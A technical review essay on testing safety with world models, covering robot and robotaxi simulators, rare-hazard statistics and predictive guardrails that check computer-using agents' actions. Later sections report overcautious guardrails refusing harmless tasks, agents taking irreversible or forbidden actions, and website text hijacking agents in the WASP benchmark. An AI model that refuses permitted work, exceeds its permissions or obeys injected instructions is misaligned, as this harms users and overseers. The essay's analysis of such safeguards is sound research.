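The paper describes two safety violations by the team's best policy in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. In the other scene, it was told to close a laptop and closed it on a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved unsafely in both.

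The two reported cases are good evidence that Veo can find real problems, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the paper does not report how many scenes were tested, how many violations were predicted or how many the team tried to reproduce. The two cases may have been chosen because they were the clearest.

The team reports that contact remains difficult to simulate, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Quevedo and colleagues had similar trouble and suggest that training videos contain far fewer frames of objects being handled than of arms moving freely. More data may fix such errors, but some aspects of contact aren't visible. A gripper resting on a hand can look nearly the same as one crushing it. *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark that adds touch signals, notes that images alone are not a reliable guide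 to force or slip.

Eight-second videos are also too short to show some consequences of an action. For example, a robot might put a cup down at the edge of a table, and someone may knock it off a minute later. The team aims to generate consistent videos of a minute or longer.

Later releases do not appear to base their safety claims on such tests. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a model that plans a robot's tasks and directs the policies that move it. As evidence of the model's safety, Hansen and Xu cite benchmarks for following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, and report that it stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes a test of whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement mentions using simulation to measure how well the model carries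 out tasks, but it does not mention Veo, and it refers readers to a technical report for details of the safety tests. Since this model directs other policies instead of producing motor commands, it makes sense to test its judgement, but such tests do not replace tests of how the arms move.

### What a clean simulated record is worth

When Veo predicts a violation, the team can rebuild the scene with a rubber hand to test the prediction, so ruling out a false alarm takes an afternoon. The team has no specific scene to rebuild when Veo predicts no violation, and how useful that result is depends on whether Veo would have shown the problem if it existed.

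Suppose there is a 10% chance that a policy has a dangerous habit. If the video model would show such a habit 90% of the time, a test in which the habit doesn't appear lowers that chance to about 1%. The same result lowers it only to about 9% if the model would show the habit 10% of the time, which is roughly the rate at which two driving models predicted collisions half a second before impact. Both figures ignore false alarms. Running more rollouts does not help if the model leaves out the hazard every time, and this is also true of a much larger simulator, such as Waymo's for robotaxis.

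A video model can miss a hazard that is not visible in the frames it is given. In one of 1X's examples, the real robot grasps a mug that was not visible in the input frames. The model predicts the arm's movement correctly but shows the gripper closing on empty space. If a child's hand had been hidden there instead of the mug, the simulation would also have shown no contact.

The 10% or 90% in this calculation is the test's recall, which the team cannot measure by confirming predicted violations alone. They would also have to run hardware trials, with props, in a random sample of the scenes that Veo passed as safe. The rebuilt scenes with cloths and toys show that this kind of comparison is practical for task success. The trials would not cover hazards that props cannot imitate, such as a person who pulls back suddenly.

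## Robotaxi simulation and the statistics of rare hazards

Several companies now build driving simulators from world models and use them to test a whole driving system before release. These tests can include hazards that the cars have rarely encountered, such as tornadoes. Because the hazards are so rare, there is little real driving data to show whether the simulated outcomes are right. A robotaxi company also cannot stage a tornado to check a prediction, whereas a robotics team can use a rubber hand to check a predicted accident.

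### What the Waymo World Model generates

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The cars' driving system uses both as input.

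Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's own driving, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can change the road layout, traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe a time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data.

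Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied set of videos, so it can generate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. The examples in the announcement include a tornado, a fire, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water.

The only evidence in the announcement is example videos. Waymo gives no figures for how often a simulated drive and a real one end the same way. It states that simulating rare events ensures that its cars can handle them long before encountering them on the road. Realistic scenes cannot support that claim, because it is about how the cars respond.

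### What other companies have published

Wayve, a British developer, released GAIA-3 in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, and can generate dangerous variations of a scene. Wayve says that simulated tests closely match real driving and that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject has fallen fivefold, but the article gives no data for either claim. Wayve and the University of Warwick were also working on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation, which suggests that it was still unclear whether the models were reliable enough for that use.

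Baidu introduced Apollo World on 3 November 2026 and already uses it to test its Apollo Go robotaxis. Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that it simulates camera and lidar data over complete trips, with cars and pedestrians that react to the robotaxi. Baidu's Liang Wang calls it "not a painter that generates videos, but an examiner of autonomous-driving safety". Using it to judge safety requires knowing its error rate, which the launch report does not include.

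*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. The model generates only camera images. A conventional simulator, AlpaSim, tracks every vehicle's position, and OmniDreams uses that layout, a text description and the previous frames to generate the next frames. A prompt can therefore make a road look wet, but the tyres will grip as well as before unless somebody also changes AlpaSim's physics.

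The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or about half a second of video. The tested car commits to its path for that long and cannot react to anything new until the next frames arrive.

To test the images, NVIDIA ran standard detectors on generated videos of 1,000 held-out scenes. The vehicle detector's average precision was 0.400 for the final model, compared with 0.221 for an intermediate version. This is evidence that vehicles appear where AlpaSim puts them. NVIDIA also compared driving policies in OmniDreams and in NuRec, which reconstructs recorded scenes. Because both are simulators, their results could agree and still differ from what would happen on a real road.

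*NVIDIA OmniDreams* also describes turning the model into a driving policy, which had collisions in 4.2% of 574 simulated scenes, against 6.9% for a larger NVIDIA policy. The model has evidently learned something useful about driving, but these collision rates do not measure the accuracy of its simulations.

### Floods and closed lanes

Within months of Waymo's announcement, its cars had trouble with two much more ordinary hazards than tornadoes. The facts come mainly from safety recall filings, which manufacturers submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. (A safety recall is a campaign to repair a defect and has nothing to do with recall as a measure of a check.)

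On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on higher-speed roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off such roads when the risk of flooding was high, and on 6 May it was still developing a final remedy. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in four cities later that month because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

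The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. Six happened in Phoenix on two days in April, when cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The filing attributes the Bay Area events to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

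The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November.

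California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways with effect from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall, which Rivers says covers 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in this recall.

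### From a generated hazard to a handled one

Waymo showed a flooded street in simulation about two months before one of its cars drove into a flooded road in April. A company can therefore simulate a hazard that its cars still cannot handle reliably. This sequence does not establish whether the simulator caused the fault or missed it. The May and June filings do not mention simulation, and Waymo may or may not have tested its cars on floods like the one in April.

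The simulated hazard has to resemble the real one in the respects that affect what the car should do. A cul-de-sac and a 40-mile-per-hour road may look equally flooded, but a car that stops on the faster road risks being hit from behind. The simulator also has to predict the consequences correctly, because if the simulated car drives through deep water undamaged, driving on looks like the correct choice. Finally, the risk scorer has to count entering the water as a failure. If it counts only collisions, a car that slows down, drives through a closed lane and hits nothing gets a perfect score.

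In April, the car detected the water, so the earliest known error was in its decision. More realistic images of floods alone would not correct that. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), an opinion column on the construction recall, similarly distinguishes failing to recognise a closure from ranking the risks wrongly. It argues that the recalls should not be read simply as a defect of world models.

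The column recommends turning each real failure into a set of simulated scenes with different speeds, cone layouts and nearby traffic, then testing the repaired software on all of them. This is sensible if the tests also cover unrelated hazards. DoNews cites research on a "seesaw effect", in which training makes a car safer in some scenes and less safe in others. The freeway defect was similar, since some cars may have entered a construction zone because their software gave too much priority to avoiding something else.

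### How many real cases a low failure rate takes

Showing that a repair works takes more real cases than one might expect. Suppose that a car meets *n* independent cases of a hazard and handles all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

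The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the car has to handle about 300 real cases of the hazard without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 470 cases in total, and if it fails twice, about 630. The same rule applies to the miss rate of a run-time check.

The cases have to be independent. Paoletto describes three Waymo cars entering the same closure on Highway 101, which is closer to one failure than to three. Likewise, 300 cars safely passing a single closure provide much less evidence than cars safely passing 300 different closures. The bound also applies to only one version of the software, so strictly speaking, an update that changes how the car responds restarts the count.

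A failure count also means little without the number of cases. Eight entries into closed lanes would be a failure rate of 1.6% if the cars had encountered 500 closures, but 0.08% if they had encountered 10,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same rule to fatal crashes, counting miles instead of cases. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. In February 2026, Waymo reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human rate.

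Road tests of a single software version are much shorter. Baidu's average more than 700,000 kilometres, according to Lucia, or roughly one six-hundredth of Kalra and Paddock's distance. Studying a specific hazard can require as much driving as studying fatal crashes. If a car came across a flooded fast road once in a million miles, collecting 300 cases would take 300 million miles of driving.

A simulator can quickly generate 10,000 floods, and if the car handles all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. This bound applies only in the simulator, and the failure rate on the road can be higher, depending on how inaccurate the simulator is.

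### Making rare events frequent

A simulator that accurately reproduces ordinary traffic will also reproduce its long uneventful stretches. Suppose that another vehicle cuts in dangerously in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those cases, or twice per million encounters. Estimating that crash rate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or 50 million simulated encounters.

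Importance sampling makes the dangerous event common in simulation, then gives each occurrence a lower weight:

weight = real frequency / simulated frequency

If the simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 encounters, there are about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The crashes have a total weight of 0.02, which divided by 10,000 gives 2 per million, as before. This estimate is as precise as the first but needs one five-thousandth as many simulations.

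In real traffic, danger usually depends on a sequence of movements, so choosing what to make more frequent is harder. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and drive normally otherwise. They removed uneventful steps from the training data because these had obscured the few informative ones. Their method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and they also used it with a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

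The weights correct for the frequency the engineers chose, but not for a wrong assumption about the real frequency or a wrong simulated outcome. In the table, the simulator always uses an assumed rate of 1 cut-in per 10,000 encounters and produces a crash in 2% of cut-ins. The crash rates are per million encounters.

| Error in the simulator | Real frequency of cut-ins | Real share that end in a crash | Estimated crash rate | True crash rate |
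|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Frequency | 1 in 2,000 | 2% | 2 | 10 |
| Outcome | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| Both | 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 2 | 50 |

More simulations would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. With a million encounters, the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 to 2.04, even in the last row, where the true rate is 50.

Errors of this size are plausible. If the assumed frequency comes from 4 cut-ins in 40,000 recorded encounters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.6 per 10,000. That uncertainty alone puts the crash rate between 0.5 and 5 per million. Predicted outcomes can be further off, since driving models with survivorship bias predicted only about one in ten collisions, which would reduce an estimate of 2 per million to 0.2.

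Importance sampling can also give unstable results if the engineers concentrate on the wrong hazard. In the example, an ordinary encounter has a weight of about 2, so a single crash in such an encounter would add 200 per million to the estimate, as much as 10,000 crashes after a cut-in.

When an engineer requests a scene in words, such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac, there may be no real-world frequency from which to calculate the scene's weight. The test can still reveal a fault that needs repair, but it cannot show how often that fault would cause harm.

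### Correcting simulations with real trials

Engineers can estimate the simulator's error by running some trials both in reality and in simulation. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, uses these pairs to correct a much larger number of simulated trials:

corrected failure rate = failure rate in all simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) in the pairs

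Suppose a car fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it fails 9 times in reality and 5 times in simulation, a difference of 4 percentage points. Adding this difference to the simulated rate gives a corrected failure rate of 8%. If the real and simulated results differ in 6 of the 100 pairs, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.4 points. The 100 real trials alone would give a standard error of 2.9 points, and matching the corrected rate's precision without simulation would take about 140 real trials.

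The pairs must be a random sample of the conditions in the larger set. The corrected rate is then right on average even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator saves few or no real trials.

SureSim, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applies this method to robot policies. It goes beyond correlations by producing a confidence interval for a policy's real success rate. In tests with a physics-based simulator, it reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%. This saving is useful when each trial takes minutes of a robot's time, but most of the real trials are still necessary.

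For rare failures, the saving can disappear. Suppose the simulated failure rate is zero and the real and simulated results agree in all 300 pairs. By the 3/*n* rule, the car could still fail in reality but not in simulation in up to 1% of cases. The upper bound on the real failure rate is therefore 1%, the same as from the 300 real trials alone, and a million more simulated trials would not lower it. A standard formula based on the observed spread would wrongly put the correction's error at zero. SureSim avoids this mistake by using intervals that remain valid for small samples.

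Closed freeway lanes are common enough for this approach. A fleet of more than 4,000 cars should be able to collect 300 varied closures, with safety drivers ready to intervene. The Waymo World Model can already start a simulation from a recorded drive. Waymo could also replay the 13 events from the June filing with the software the cars were running at the time. If the simulated car entered the construction zone in all 13 replays, Waymo could be 95% confident that the simulator misses at most 21% of such failures. In practice that limit would be higher, because seven of the events happened on the same day.

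Without real trials, engineers have no data for correcting the simulator, and the upper bound on its error is 100%. They can look for a substitute, such as a shallow basin of water on a test track in place of a flooded road, but tornadoes have no such substitute. Using results from the basin also assumes that the simulator's error is the same there as on a flooded road, which only real floods could confirm.

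## Guardrails that predict what a computer-using agent's action will do

A computer-using agent is a language model that operates software by clicking, typing and running commands. A single step can delete a file or send a password to a stranger. Language models learn from manuals, forum posts and code, which document the effects of such actions well. A language model can therefore serve as a world model for software, often without special training. It predicts in words what a candidate action will change on the screen or in the agent's tools.

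### Planning on websites

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early planner of this kind. Suppose an agent has to find a disk on a shopping site. It might click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. For each candidate action, a language model describes how the page would change. Given a second prompt, a language model then rates the described result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings for each candidate and executes the one with the highest average.

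WebDreamer can also look further ahead by imagining the agent's next action, but looking only one step ahead worked best. With GPT-4o as both agent and world model, it completed 23.6% of 233 tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites that can be reset. An agent that did not plan completed 17.6%. A tree search, which tries actions on the site and backtracks, completed 26.2% but took more than four times as long as WebDreamer on shopping tasks. On live websites, backtracking is often impossible because an agent cannot undo actions such as submitting an order or creating an account. There, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on one set of tasks and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another.

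These gains depend on the world model. With a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, no better than without planning. After Gu and colleagues trained that model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, success rose to 21.9%.

WebDreamer scores progress, so it could rate a click highly even if the click also made the user's address public. That effect might not appear on the next page, because much of a website's state is on a server that the agent cannot observe. A guardrail has to check for such effects explicitly.

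### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) describes a guardrail of the same name. The paper's main example is an agent that has to get a Python project running. The instructions do not mention a virtual environment, which would give the project its own copy of Python, so the agent changes the computer's base Python version instead. A check that considers only the present would classify this as a harmless upgrade. The project may now run, but the package manager and important system services break because they depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

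SafePred works as follows:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of policies, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes a candidate.
3. The world model, a second language model, receives the candidate, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and the policies. It makes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen.
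4. It also makes a long-term prediction: whether the action will advance the task, obstruct later steps or cause something irreversible.
5. It lists the policies that the action would violate and gives a risk score between 0 and 1.
6. If the score is at most 0.7, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, SafePred blocks it, explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

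For the long-term prediction, Chen and colleagues ask the model for a single summary of the consequences rather than a rollout, because step-by-step predictions drift away from the real state. The model produces the prediction, the risk score and the advice from one prompt, so if it wrongly predicts that a command is harmless, the score and the advice will probably be wrong too. The published algorithm limits the number of attempts but does not specify what the agent should do when it runs out.

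SafePred also defines risk broadly enough to include a lack of progress. It gave a score of 0.8 both to an agent that was about to follow a document's instruction to email a stranger and to an agent that kept reopening the same bookmark dialog. Part of its function is therefore to help the agent finish its task.

### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and 84 tasks from WASP, where text on a website is meant to hijack the agent. The agent was GPT-4o, and the world model was Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that checks actions without predicting their consequences, also used Qwen3-Max.

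| Guardrail | OS-Harm, complied with policies | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, complied with policies | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

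SafePred led on both benchmarks without reducing task completion, which is unusual for a guardrail. On OS-Harm, it used 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as the unguarded agent. It also took about three times as long as that agent, roughly the same time as HarmonyGuard.

SafePred was built to prevent delayed harm, but delayed harm plays only a small part in these results. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as involving long-term risk. The unguarded agent complied with the policies in 41 of them, and the agent with SafePred complied in all 44. The general safety prompt also produced compliance in all 44, but the agent then completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, which is its rate for all 100 tasks. The paper's other figures imply that the agent with SafePred completed 11 of the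 44 (25%), one more than the unguarded agent. Almost all of the improvement in completion therefore came from tasks with immediate risks.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms. They also took SafePred's policies from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the policies already identified which kinds of violation mattered. A company writing its own policies would not have that advantage.

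### A phone guardrail that refuses

Phones raise the same problem, since one tap can complete a purchase. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first rejects openly harmful user instructions. Before each action, a model then predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the action is labeled unsafe, SeerGuard ends the task instead of having the agent propose a better action.

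Yu and colleagues tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. They report weighted scores, such as:

risk-cost score = 0.8 × share of high-risk tasks completed + 0.2 × share of low-risk tasks refused

Because the paper gives each score for several weights, one can solve for the underlying rates. The table shows them without and with SeerGuard.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
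|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, a substantial improvement. But the two stronger agents failed about a quarter more of the harmless tasks, which makes it hard to accept Yu and colleagues' description of the loss of usability as minimal. On a separate set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings, SeerGuard's model had a recall of 79%. Its precision was 66%, because it also flagged about 40% of the safe recordings.

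Better prediction did not automatically improve risk detection. MobileWorld, a model trained to predict screens but not to judge safety, correctly answered 71.4% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 70.2% for the model it was built on. However, it identified 51% of unsafe recordings, while the original model identified 64%. SeerGuard's model, trained both to predict screens and to judge safety, answered 76.2% of the questions correctly, and people answered 83.2%.

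### Optional advice and forced checks

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether predictions are the reason such guardrails work. It compared three degrees of integration between the agent and a world model. In the first, the agent acts without an external prediction. In the second, it may ask the world model for advice but need not follow it. In the third, a guardrail modelled on SafePred checks each eligible candidate action and blocks those it rates as too risky. The agent and the world model were usually the same language model.

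The tests used HarnessAudit, a set of digital office workflows, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. On HarnessAudit, safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when an agent uses forbidden tools, opens records outside its role or passes on protected information. Task completion is also scored, with partial credit. On IS-Bench, safe success is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and is confirmed to have passed the safety checks.

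| Agent | Safety adherence, no prediction | Safety adherence, optional advice | Safety adherence, forced check | Digital task completion, no prediction → forced check | Household safe success, no prediction → forced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
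| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Forced checking raised safety adherence on digital tasks for all four agents, by 6.7 points on average. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be partly chance, because Qwen's adherence without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three comparisons by Zhao and colleagues. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly became safer, and GLM did worse. On digital tasks, forced checking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agents without predictions, and on household tasks it used 3.2 times as many.

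Optional advice made almost no difference on average. The agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. After receiving advice on digital tasks, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the change replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20% of the relevant cases. When Qwen was the agent and a different model, Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the world model, optional advice lowered safety adherence by about five points and forced checking raised it by about three.

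### Recall at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven prediction models on recorded runs. At the first horizon, a model judged whether the candidate action was risky, and at the sixth, whether the fifth action after it was. Recall often fell sharply after the first horizon, while accuracy held up because most recorded actions are safe. The decline was not steady, and recall stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments.

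This task is harder than a guardrail's. The model had to predict both the agent's next action and its consequences, and it got no credit for predicting the right harm one step too early. A guardrail can be useful without identifying the exact step if it predicts that a candidate action will eventually lead to harm. Still, the result gives little support to the claim that language models can foresee delayed risks.

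Models often did worse at detecting risks in household tasks when they received general safety advice instead of the rules for the task.

### Irrelevant and inverted predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions during forced checks to find out which parts of them the agent uses. In one test, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. With Qwen, safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, so the safety gain did not depend on an informative explanation. But task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The explanation seems to have helped the agent find a safe way to finish the task instead of giving up.

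In this test, Zhao and colleagues removed the explanation, the suggested action and the numerical score, but kept the original judgement of whether the candidate action was risky. The world model's forecast could therefore still determine which actions the guardrail blocked. The GLM agent showed the same pattern as the Qwen agent, but with Gemini, both safety and completion fell.

In another test, they inverted the forecast, so the guardrail passed actions judged risky and blocked those judged safe. The table lists safety adherence first, then task completion.

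| Check | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result from a sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Safety adherence was highest when the guardrail's predictions were inverted. Most proposed actions are safe, so the inverted guardrail blocks most of them. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, and Gemini got a perfect safety score while completing hardly any of its work. A safety score is therefore meaningful only alongside a completion score.

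The last row replaces the prediction with the observed result of executing the candidate action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety adherence by 10 points over normal predictions but made little difference to the other two agents' safety. None of the three avoided all violations. The sandbox tests one action at a time against the available safety checks. A violation could still get through if those checks did not cover it, or if it arose only from a combination of actions.

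Records of individual runs show other ways a check can fail. One agent asked for advice before submitting a compliance report. The forecast showed no violations, so the agent submitted the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's output included the fact that the strip was still on, but its risk score was only 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

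### Foresight or a second look

A predictive guardrail uses another model call to review the action, reminds the agent of the rules, blocks some actions, and makes the agent reconsider. A guardrail that makes no predictions could do all of these.

On WASP, SafePred raised policy compliance by 42.8 percentage points over the unguarded agent. HarmonyGuard, which does not predict consequences, raised it by 38.1 points with the same underlying model. The difference is only four tasks out of 84, and it may not come from prediction, because SafePred also makes the agent revise its plan. When both guardrails only had to label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

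Chen and colleagues also tested SafePred with parts removed on the 44 tasks with long-term risk. Without long-term prediction, compliance fell from 44 tasks to 41, and removing plan revision had the same effect. Three failures in each case are too few to separate the contributions of the two parts.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for prediction, using a different design in which the guardrail predicts the next latent state instead of writing a description. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a small network updates a summary of the run and predicts the state that would follow the candidate action. Two risk scorers then estimate whether the action is immediately dangerous and whether risk has been building over several steps. For example, an agent could expose an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared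 folder and later creating a public link, even though each step looks routine.

When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead of the predicted one, recall fell only from 77.2% to 76.1%, but the share of safe runs with a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. Prediction therefore helped mainly to identify suspicious-looking actions that were harmless. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

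These results suggest that current language-model guardrails improve safety mostly by reviewing and blocking actions, and less by predicting their consequences. A direct test would compare SafePred with a guardrail that uses the same model, policies and revision procedure but makes no prediction. A second test would block the same number of actions at random, to measure how much safety comes just from making the agent try again.

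### Why SafePred looked stronger in its own tests

The two main studies agree that forced checks make agents safer on digital tasks. They differ on the size of the gain and on whether the agent also gets more work done. Several differences in their design help explain this:

- **Tasks:** Hidden instructions on a website often ask for something unrelated to the user's task, which SafePred's rule about serving the task can catch. HarnessAudit also tests whether an agent reads a record that it has no permission to open, even when the record seems relevant to its work.
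- **Metrics:** SafePred's 97.6% is the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies, as judged by a language model. Qwen's 85.1 in the November study is an average score with penalties of different sizes, so the two numbers cannot be compared directly.
- **Baselines:** The unguarded GPT-4o agent complied in only 54.8% of WASP tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement. Its advice also came from a different model, Qwen3-Max. In the November study, the agent usually received advice from a copy of itself.
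- **Completion:** SafePred's agent completed few OS-Harm tasks unaided, so warnings about loops and wrong turns could help it. The unguarded agents on HarnessAudit already scored 84 to 90 for completion and had less to gain from coaching.

Which model gives the advice seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-Max with a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, the agent complied in 94% of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 23%, one percentage point more than without a guardrail. They trained this model on larger models' predictions for OS-Harm itself, so even that result may be optimistic.

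SafePred also did much worse when Lin and colleagues tested it on other benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, where risk builds up over many steps, it flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones. In a live test with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases, it raised the safety rate from 18.8% to 41.7%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94.2% to 67.3%. With DreamGuard, the safety rate was 72.9% and the completion rate was 90.4%. Lin and colleagues were promoting DreamGuard, which they had trained on part of SafetyDrift, and they may not have set up SafePred as well as its developers would. Even so, their results give good reason to doubt that the 97.6% compliance rate would carry over to other tasks.

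### Agents with a perfect simulator

Agents can misuse even correct predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks included moving through rooms, controlling a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. With access to the copy, six models succeeded less often on average, one did equally well and two improved slightly. Instructing the models to simulate before acting lowered average performance further.

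The models differed widely in how often they used the copy. GPT-5 used it in 21% of cases. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all cases, and its success rate dropped from 35% to 27%. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Runs with many simulations failed more often, although this may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard.

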